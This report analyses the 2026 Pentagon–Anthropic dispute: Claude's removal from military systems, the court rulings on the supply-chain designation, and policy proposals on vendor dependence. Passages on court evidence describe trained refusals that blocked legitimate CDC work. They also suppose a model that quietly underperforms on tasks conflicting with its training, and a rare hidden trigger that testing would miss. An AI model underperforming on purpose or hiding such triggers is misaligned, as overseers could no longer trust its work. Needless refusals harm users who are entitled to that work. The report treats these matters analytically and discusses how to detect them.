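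### The orders, and a war already under way

Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump published his order to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's announcement followed.

Hegseth and Trump still needed Anthropic's help. Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the Department for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. Amodei had already offered repeatedly to help the Department move to another vendor, so the threat may have been unnecessary.

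Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, but negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon announced that the designation had taken effect. Fortune (2026) noted that this appeared to rule out further talks.

Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, then sent a memo giving all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Reuters and CBS News date the memo to 6 March, and the court dates it to 5 March. Products were to be removed first from systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, as Alper reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work. Davies alone could grant exemptions,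 and only for critical operations "where no viable alternative exists".

The war with Iran began at the end of February, and the military kept using Claude to help fight it. A retired admiral, Mark Montgomery, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, using AI to do work that used to take days of analysis. He did not say how much of this was due to Claude. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

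Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The health department told staff on 2 March to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

The comparison suggests that most of the military's delay came from the classified systems and the operations that used them. An office can stop using a chatbot and put up with the inconvenience, but a command in the middle of a war needs a working replacement first. The court files record when agencies cut off access but not when their staff had an equally good tool again, so the speed of the civilian removals is weak evidence of how much they disrupted agencies' work.

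### A deadline that slipped by a month

The Department's target date moved twice, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026):

| Date of order | Issued by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

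The second Davies memo was almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A week earlier, a judge had temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic but left the Department free to change suppliers lawfully. Davies may have reissued the order on different grounds because of that ruling. If so, the lawsuit caused four weeks of the delay, rather than any technical difficulty.

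The order took even longer to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo, although the document was less than a page long. The laboratory's contractors received formal notice in July, though some had heard earlier. The notice gave them about three weeks to report every use of Anthropic's products and another month to remove them.

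Contractors could not always tell what to report, because an application they bought from another company might use Claude. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises government contractors, told Alper that firms might also struggle to prove that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The number of requests the Department received or granted is not public.

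### Forecasts and results

The longest forecasts came from people outside the government's leadership. Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. Users inside the Department had also estimated that the whole replacement could take up to 18 months.

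On 10 September, six and a half months after the order, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he also said that all the work in Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". If he was right, the Department finished in less than half the time given in the longest forecast.

The Star reported in late May that the military still relied heavily on Claude for Maven's classified operations, and the Department was still testing replacements. Together with Michael's account, this implies that Maven changed models sometime in the summer, three to six months after the order.

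The BBC's sources contradicted Michael, placing Claude in Maven around the start of October, when the Department said its use had ended. Michael was responsible for the policy and had reason to present it as a success, while the BBC's sources may have seen only part of a system used by every combatant command. Both accounts could be accurate if Maven's main functions had switched to other models but some users' workflows still relied on Claude. It is also unclear what Michael was counting. Moving 90% of applications would be a smaller achievement if the remaining 10% included the most heavily used ones or the hardest to move.

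Even an October completion date would be well ahead of the 12 to 18 months Saunders described. One reason is that Saunders was talking about certifying a replacement system, but the Department kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Department also had other vendors willing to replace Anthropic. xAI had signed a contract for classified work before Hegseth's ultimatum, OpenAI announced a deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and the agreements with eight companies followed in May.

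A deadline from the president probably helped too, though political pressure does not always speed up accreditation. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Tucker reported that it arrived on 31 August. The forecast was wrong by almost two months, even though it was made only three weeks ahead and the platform was unclassified.

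Claude also kept working during the seven-month change of supplier, which keeps the monthly loss from disruption low. If Claude had disappeared on 27 February, commands in the Iran war would have had no approved alternative for weeks at least, judging by Stanley's estimate. Nobody has published an estimate of the loss that would have caused.

### Spreadsheets, slow-rolling and mixed verdicts

As the orders reached staff across the Pentagon, some went back to doing by hand what Claude had done for them. One official told Reuters that people were querying large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which they had used widely, and faced losing the agents they had built to search data. A person familiar with Maven said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

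Not everyone complied promptly. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the two sides to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Delaying in the hope of a settlement made the removal harder, because each new workflow built on Claude added to the work of leaving.

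Smaller companies moved sooner. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A start-up that depends on military contracts has more to lose by waiting than a Pentagon office does, and it probably has less to rebuild.

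Users disagreed about the replacements. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A senior official acknowledged developers' frustration over Claude Code but said they should not rely on one tool. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

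These opinions are months apart, and frontier models improve quickly. The contractor was describing Grok as it was in early spring. Michael's users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. A model on a classified network stays the same until officials approve a newer version, and the Department had little reason to approve one for a product it was removing. Neither opinion establishes how the best available Claude would have compared with the best available rival in September.

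One official described a much larger difference to Vincent, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the platform, GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, so adding Claude to it would not by itself have solved the problem.

The trial with 25 expert users could have provided better evidence, but the Department has not published its results. The trial also measured which models the users favoured, and people may favour a fast or familiar model over one that makes fewer mistakes. An analyst can see immediately that a model is slow, but may never learn that it left an important report out of a summary.

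The effect of Claude's removal on military operations is unknown. The Department changed models during a war in which targets, weapons and tactics were also changing, so even someone with access to the classified records would find it hard to isolate the effect of the new model. There is also no public figure for the total cost. Much of it fell on contractors or took the form of staff time, which the Department might not have recorded as a cost of removing Claude.

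### The NSA and Mythos

On 7 April, five days after Davies ordered the removal for the second time, Anthropic announced Mythos. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access.

According to news reports cited in the US District Court's August ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. So had NASA, which had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks before. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use the model. On 17 April Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials, in talks the court record describes as "productive and constructive". In late August the judge wrote that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

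The court relied on press reports that the NSA was using Mythos, and it is unclear whether the agency had one of Davies's exemptions. It is also unclear whether the NSA used it on classified networks or only to examine software for weaknesses. Using it only to examine software would be a much smaller exception to the ban.

The Department depended on Claude in Maven because the model was built into the system, but it could replace Claude given time and was removing it. Agencies were also seeking Mythos, another Anthropic model, which had no substitute for a few months because no rival had yet shown the same ability to exploit software flaws.

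The Department did not change its official position. In September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. Michael said the same month that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk.

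### What happened to the four policy options

The government left its supplier during wartime, with an exception. This is evidence against the strongest version of lock-in, in which a buyer cannot leave at all. The difficulty of switching still affected how it left. The Department gave itself six months, took about seven, and kept using a product it called a security risk in the meantime. Few other buyers could leave on the same terms. The Department had several American developers eager to replace Anthropic, while a smaller country might have found none that would adapt a model to its classified networks.

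Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during private talks, but it kept the other two after Hegseth's ultimatum. The Department had little commercial leverage. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200m over two years, and the company's annual revenue was $14bn, so losing the contract would have cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue. Officials had also told reporters how much they needed Claude, which made a threat to stop using it less believable. But Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a deal was still possible after the government had announced the exclusion, so dependence alone does not explain the failure to reach one.

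Anthropic's two restrictions had been in the policy from the start, and it was the Department that wanted a change, so Anthropic's position was not hold-up. The Department still regarded the restrictions as a veto.

The government never set its own rules for Claude. Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, the only instrument that might have let the government keep the model without the restrictions. He got the "any lawful use" standard from other vendors. Troops continued to use Claude, whose terms he had publicly rejected, until the last system changed over.

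The government's dependence on Claude delayed the penalty but did not prevent it. Defence start-ups began dropping Claude within days, but the Department kept it for months. Trade groups representing contractors told the court that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, so the penalty also hurt companies that had done nothing to provoke it. The courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

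Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the military contract was worth. A potential loss of that size is a strong deterrent to a developer considering whether to refuse a government's terms. The deterrent is somewhat weakened by agencies' interest in Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, which they were seeking within two months of the order to stop using the company's products.

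## Who controls a deployed model: court records and rival views

The Department's formal case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March 2026. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A vendor with that power would leave soldiers as exposed as the Ukrainian troops whose Starlink terminals reportedly stopped working around Kherson.

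Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. The evidence in those cases covers four ways a vendor might control a model after supplying it: intervening in the running model, enforcing contract terms, training the model to refuse certain requests, and changing later versions. Anthropic had far more control over a model before delivery than after.

### Remote access

Anthropic executives said in sworn statements that once Claude Gov was running on the Department's systems, the company could not access it, alter it or shut it down, or see what users typed. The government produced no evidence to the contrary, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the point as undisputed.

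The Department retreated from its original claim as the case went on. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

In this respect, a model installed on a customer's network is like a Stinger missile in a depot, at least until the licence ends. But Claude ran on Amazon's cloud and inside Palantir's software, so those two companies were probably better placed than Anthropic to interrupt it. An office that uses a model on the developer's own servers has less protection because the developer can close its account.

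### Contract terms

The two limits at the centre of the dispute, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were only contract terms, agreed to by the contractors whose platforms carried Claude. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored prompts for risk. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

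If the military had used Claude for a banned purpose, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else. It could then have gone to court or declined to supply another model, but neither step would have stopped the operation. In his memo, Michael accused the company of seeking an "operational veto". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

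A contract term that the vendor cannot enforce still limits a customer that intends to honor it. A military command that respects the contract will not plan an operation around a forbidden use, and a contractor such as Palantir has its own agreement with Anthropic to protect. The two sides may also disagree about what a term means while an operation is under way. The D.C. Circuit federal appeals court pointed to a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. In what appears to be the same episode, Amodei confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

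### Refusals trained into the model

Training lets a vendor keep some control over a deployed model without access to it or the customer's cooperation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow written principles it calls a constitution. The effects of this training remain when the model runs on networks that Anthropic cannot see.

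The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied heavily on this. It noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

In one such case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The California court did not describe the prompts. They may have been legitimate public health questions about dangerous pathogens, which a model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons might refuse. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

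The CDC incident is good evidence that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, the version the military uses, because the CDC was not using it. Claude Gov shares some of the commercial version's protections, so it could also have refused a request, but Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over use, its government customers had never complained about Claude's performance.

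A trained refusal is also less flexible for the vendor than a contract term, which it can waive by email. The vendor cannot lift a refusal in a model it has no access to. Users may be able to reword the request. If that fails, they may need a different version of the model, which would have to be tested and approved.

### New versions

A deployed Claude model is static. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and the cloud providers test before approving. Michael's memo, however, warned of "drift", in which Claude's performance might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

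The Department's remaining fear was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy views. Judge Lin gave this little weight. The Department decides when to install a new version, and its testers run prompts based on real tasks and compare the answers with known baselines and human responses. The government presented no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change. It had also audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum, also sets rules on changes by vendors.

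The judge ruled on the evidence in front of her, but testing may be less reliable than that evidence suggested. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, testers who try 5,000 random prompts have about a 61% chance of missing the fault. A saboteur could make the trigger even rarer. However, this risk applies to any vendor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" AI models.

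A vendor can also exercise control openly by declining to supply the next version. The customer keeps a working model, but it falls further behind as rival models improve.

### Behaviour that neither side chose

A model can also act in ways that neither the vendor nor the customer wants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models, including Claude, can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgements in their training data. The risk is greater when a model carries out tasks with little or no human supervision.

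Two of the appeals judges raised a similar worry at a hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas said the concern remained that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the companies replacing it also supply language models.

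Some departures would be hard to notice. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model did worse work on tasks whose stated purpose conflicted with its training, instead of refusing them. Users would receive a finished answer and might not suspect anything.

A ministry could look for this behaviour by giving a model the same tasks under different descriptions, but it would need many tasks. If the model completed 90% of them under one description and 80% under the other, the ministry would need about 200 independent tasks under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation.

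For a military user, silent underperformance may be worse than a refusal, because an analyst can turn to another tool if Claude refuses a request but may act on a poor answer without knowing it is poor.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Department had used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

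| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Valid finding of risk | No | Yes |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Due process | Violated | Satisfied |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a company does not become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Department had not followed required procedures. The law requires the defence secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was available but did not explain why, and the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not say which measures he had considered. The Department's regulations call for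 a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

On retaliation, the judge relied largely on the government's own words. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth had also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. The judge ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect, because the government had not shown there was an emergency. She did not require the Department to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

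The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion of Claude under § 4713, which defines risk more broadly. The definition covers the possibility that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its function. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude carried such a risk. It cited the restrictions trained into the model, the occasions when they had blocked government users, and the uncertainty over the overseas operation. The majority also found the process fair, because the Department notified Anthropic promptly and then let the company contest the exclusion. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

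The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had kept expanding their relationship. The Department acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces.

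Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

The two readings of the statutes can coexist, because a restriction that a vendor openly builds into its model might count as manipulation under one law without being an adversary's sabotage under the other. The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. The timing strongly supports the majority, since Anthropic had advocated publicly for years without being penalized. Judge Lin's evidence better explains why the response was so severe, because the Department could have ended the contract without trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The refusal may have caused the break, and the public quarrel may have made the punishment harsher. The California case also covered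 broader measures than the case before the appeals court.

The Department's dependence on Claude makes some of the evidence about its motives harder to interpret. In the D.C. case, Anthropic pointed out that the Department was demanding up to six more months of service from a supposed security risk. A buyer with no replacement might do this even if its fears were genuine. Dependence could also explain Michael's email of 4 March saying a deal was close, which Judge Lin treated as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. But the email is hard to reconcile with the Department's claim that less intrusive measures were unavailable, because an acceptable contract would have been one.

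The war also affected how much scrutiny the Department faced at first. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

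### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and no decision on the petition had been reported by 20 November.

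Some lawyers think the majority read the statute too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to interpret key terms, although statements in Congress point to a narrower set of threats. CCIA (2026), in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. But part of the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as developers commonly do.

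Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast. A rehearing could restore Anthropic's eligibility for defence work but would not require the Department to buy Claude.

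### The Department's case against a private veto

The courts had to decide only whether the government had acted lawfully, not who ought to set the limits on military AI.

The Department believes that officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight, within the law. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change a statute, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A company's limits may also be vague. A military that uses several vendors could face a different list of forbidden uses for each model, and a commander under attack has no time to work out which list applies.

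Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Department in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

This argument is much stronger when the government depends on one vendor. While Claude was the only model in use on the classified networks, a limit in Anthropic's contract was in practice a limit on what the military could do with AI there. If three rivals had also been approved, the military would only have had to choose another model for some tasks. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from". If those vendors had been ready on the classified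 networks, Anthropic could not have had a veto.

Even at its strongest, the argument is a better reason to leave a vendor than to penalise it. The Department could have ended the veto by replacing Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

### Anthropic's case for declining a sale

Anthropic says it based its limits on what it knew about the product. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" rather than doubts about the Department's military judgement. An engineer who knows that a part fails under a certain load should say so and may refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the customer can still buy from someone else.

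Reliability is a better argument for the limit on weapons than for the one on surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a technical fault. But it also objected that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a perfectly reliable model would make that concern worse. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its position was partly moral. A company can decline business on moral grounds too, but it can't then claim that its technical knowledge is enough to decide the question.

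Dependence weakens the assurance that the buyer may go elsewhere. The Department needed about seven months to leave, and during that time alternatives were mostly unavailable on the networks that mattered. However, Anthropic did not add the limits after the Department had become dependent on it. If it had, its claim that it was simply declining a sale would be much weaker.

A seller's freedom to refuse is easier to defend if the seller gives the customer time to replace the product. Anthropic's offer to help with the transition partly met this condition. A ministry could require such help in the original contract, so that it would not depend on the vendor's goodwill during a dispute.

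### Leaving the limits to Congress

A third view, found in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, is that neither side should settle these questions in a contract. A contract binds only the parties to it, and officials can negotiate it in private. Its limits may also disappear if the government changes supplier. When the Department replaced Claude, other companies accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused.

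A statute would apply to every model and would outlast any one supplier. It would also address the weakness in both sides' positions. The "any lawful use" standard is reassuring only if the law covers what AI can now do, and Anthropic complained that surveillance law does not. If Anthropic is right, changing the law is the most direct remedy.

Congress could set rules even for a supplier that the military cannot replace, because a law doesn't depend on a threat to switch vendors. But a rule about how the military uses AI would not make a model perform a task it was trained to refuse, or require a company to sell its next version. Congress would also depend on the Department and its vendors to explain what happens on classified networks.

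Congress may not act in time, or at all. It banned the RD-180 rocket engine and then repeatedly relaxed the ban because the military had no replacement. Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) records that in March 2026 a group of leaders in national security, business and technology wrote to the heads of the armed services committees to object to the threatened designation. Hegseth's notices to Congress omitted the discussion of alternatives that the law required, and the government argued in court that the omission was harmless because Congress had not asked for more. New oversight powers may also go unused if legislators do not use the ones they already have.

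### Taking control back from industry

Toh and Mullins, who criticised the Pentagon for paying to develop a Maven system that Palantir owns, think the problem is how much public power industry already holds. On that view, the dispute over Anthropic's two limits is too narrow. Even if the Department wins, it will still rent its most important software from a few companies that decide how to train the models and when to replace them, and a more compliant vendor may be just as hard to leave.

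The court evidence supports part of this. Anthropic could not access or change a deployed model, but it had chosen Claude's principles and refusals long before any soldier used it. The Department could test the model and accept or reject it, but could not easily have made different choices itself. A state that wanted more control would have to own model weights and training data, or at least employ enough specialists to retrain an open-weight model and judge a vendor's claims for itself.

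For the Department and Anthropic, dependence complicates an argument about who controls a deployed model. For advocates of public ownership, it is the main objection to relying on a private vendor. Finding a second vendor only partly addresses this objection, since both vendors may want similar terms. But public ownership doesn't guarantee choice. The Army owns the Holston explosives plant and still depends on it. A government that trained its own model might also have to accept a weaker one, as it would with most open-weight models today.

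State ownership of the model would also remove a check on the government. Anthropic's refusal forced a public argument about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which might not have happened if the Department had controlled Claude from the start. People who distrust both the companies and the government would need another check on a state-owned model, such as courts or legislators with access to the classified record of its use.

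## Measures meant to restore choice and the evidence for them

In May 2026 Michael promised that the Department would "never again" be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. By September, Vincent reported, he was saying that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

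The government can try to restore choice by approving more vendors, changing its purchasing rules and contracts, making its software easier to move between vendors, or running models itself. Most of these measures are too new to have been tested under pressure.

### Eight agreements and two named models

Having several approved vendors makes it easier for the Department to leave any one of them and strengthens its bargaining position. The May agreements covered eight companies, but not all of them could replace Claude. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google make frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter mainly for their clouds, and Nvidia for its chips. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had yet to release a model publicly by July, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth.

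A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in May that some of the eight companies were on contract while others were still settling the details. It was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation to operate on the classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

When Michael described Maven's new models in September, he named only ChatGPT and Grok. The full list may be longer, since the Department does not publish what runs on its classified networks. Even two models are a clear improvement on one, because analysts could send at least some of their work to Grok if OpenAI withdrew.

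The War Department's own usage figures are weak evidence of choice. The Department announced in May that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months and had sent it "tens of millions" of prompts. That is about 15 to 75 prompts per person, or roughly one to four a week. Gemini was the only outside company's frontier model on the portal at the time, so these figures measure the spread of a single vendor's product.

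The Department did not announce any payments under the May agreements, so the cost of the extra vendors is not publicly known. Adding a vendor may now be much faster. Newer AI companies say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, compared with 18 months or more before the dispute, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*.

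If those companies are right, this may be the most valuable change so far, since much of the difficulty of leaving a vendor is the wait for a replacement. But they are describing their own admission to a market they want to enter, and other approvals have been slower. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon join it. Both became available almost nine months later, and only for unclassified work.

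The dispute also brought smaller companies to the Department's attention. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals were calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Companies that small could compete to supply tools for particular tasks but are unlikely to train a replacement for a frontier model.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that having several models also lets users compare answers and learn sooner that the systems differ in accuracy and speed. This would make a later switch easier, because staff would already know the alternative's weaknesses.

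### Failures that could reach several vendors

ChatGPT and Grok both reach Maven's users through Palantir, so a dispute with Palantir, or a fault in its software, could cut off both. If two vendors each have an independent 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, the chance of losing both is 1%. If both also depend on an integrator with a 5% chance of failing, that rises to about 6%. Adding a third vendor's model to the same application would still leave about a 5% chance of losing all three.

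The models may also run on the same cloud, though the Department has not disclosed which companies host which models on its classified networks. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told Nextgov/FCW that defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their services work together, Defense One reported. Oracle would gain from such a policy because customers could leave its larger competitors more easily. But the Navy already had contracts available with four cloud providers when NAVSEA concluded that only Microsoft could do its work.

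A shared portal creates a similar risk because its faults and missing features affect every model offered through it. According to Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks*, users were to get the new tools through GenAI.mil. That portal handles only unclassified information, so classified users need a separate version or another route.

The eight companies also agreed to the same broad standard, "lawful operational use". Warren asked Hegseth whether the detailed terms were identical, and whether he had offered any company narrower language that he had not offered Anthropic. If the terms are identical, commanders would not have to remember a different list of forbidden uses for each model, and a court ruling or new law on what counts as lawful could affect every vendor at once.

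Models from different companies may refuse the same request, since developers commonly train them to avoid similar dangers. Officials would have to test the models on the same sensitive tasks to find out whether they do.

### What Trump ordered in June

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". A draft had urged agencies to use several AI providers, according to ThePrint's *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. The signed order only directs agencies to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". It sets no minimum number and does not require any office to keep a second model ready, so an agency could approve several models and still build all its software around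 one.

Several other orders in the memorandum could make switching easier:

| Order | Deadline | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for access to advanced computing, including high-security facilities | 3 September 2026 | Less reliance on commercial clouds |
| Update purchasing to add models from multiple vendors | 3 October 2026 | More vendors to choose from |
| Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | 3 October 2026 | Less repeated integration work |
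| Submit standard methods for testing national security AI | 3 October 2026 | Easier comparison of models |

No one has publicly confirmed that agencies met the October deadline for purchasing. Trump did not require them to report to the White House when they finished, though he did require this for the testing methods. The faster approvals that AI companies described in May came before the memorandum, so it cannot have caused them. It also cannot explain the whole expansion of GenAI.mil, which officials had been planning since December.

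Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This would change little for a model like Claude Gov, since Anthropic had no access to it after delivery.

The rule matters more for clouds and integrators, which could interrupt a service they run. Amazon could still switch off a server even if its contract forbade it. Taken literally, the order might require the government to run important systems on its own computers. It also doesn't stop a vendor from leaving a deployed model running but declining to supply the next version.

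Another provision directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The exceptions allow for cases where the government still needs a supplier whose conduct it rejects. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) identified the NSA's use of Mythos as the obvious candidate for an exception.

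Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum addresses a wider problem of relying on single suppliers, but that officials will have to carry it out contract by contract. She was still waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". The order to drop uncooperative vendors could also undermine the order to add more vendors, particularly if the leading developer objects to the government's terms.

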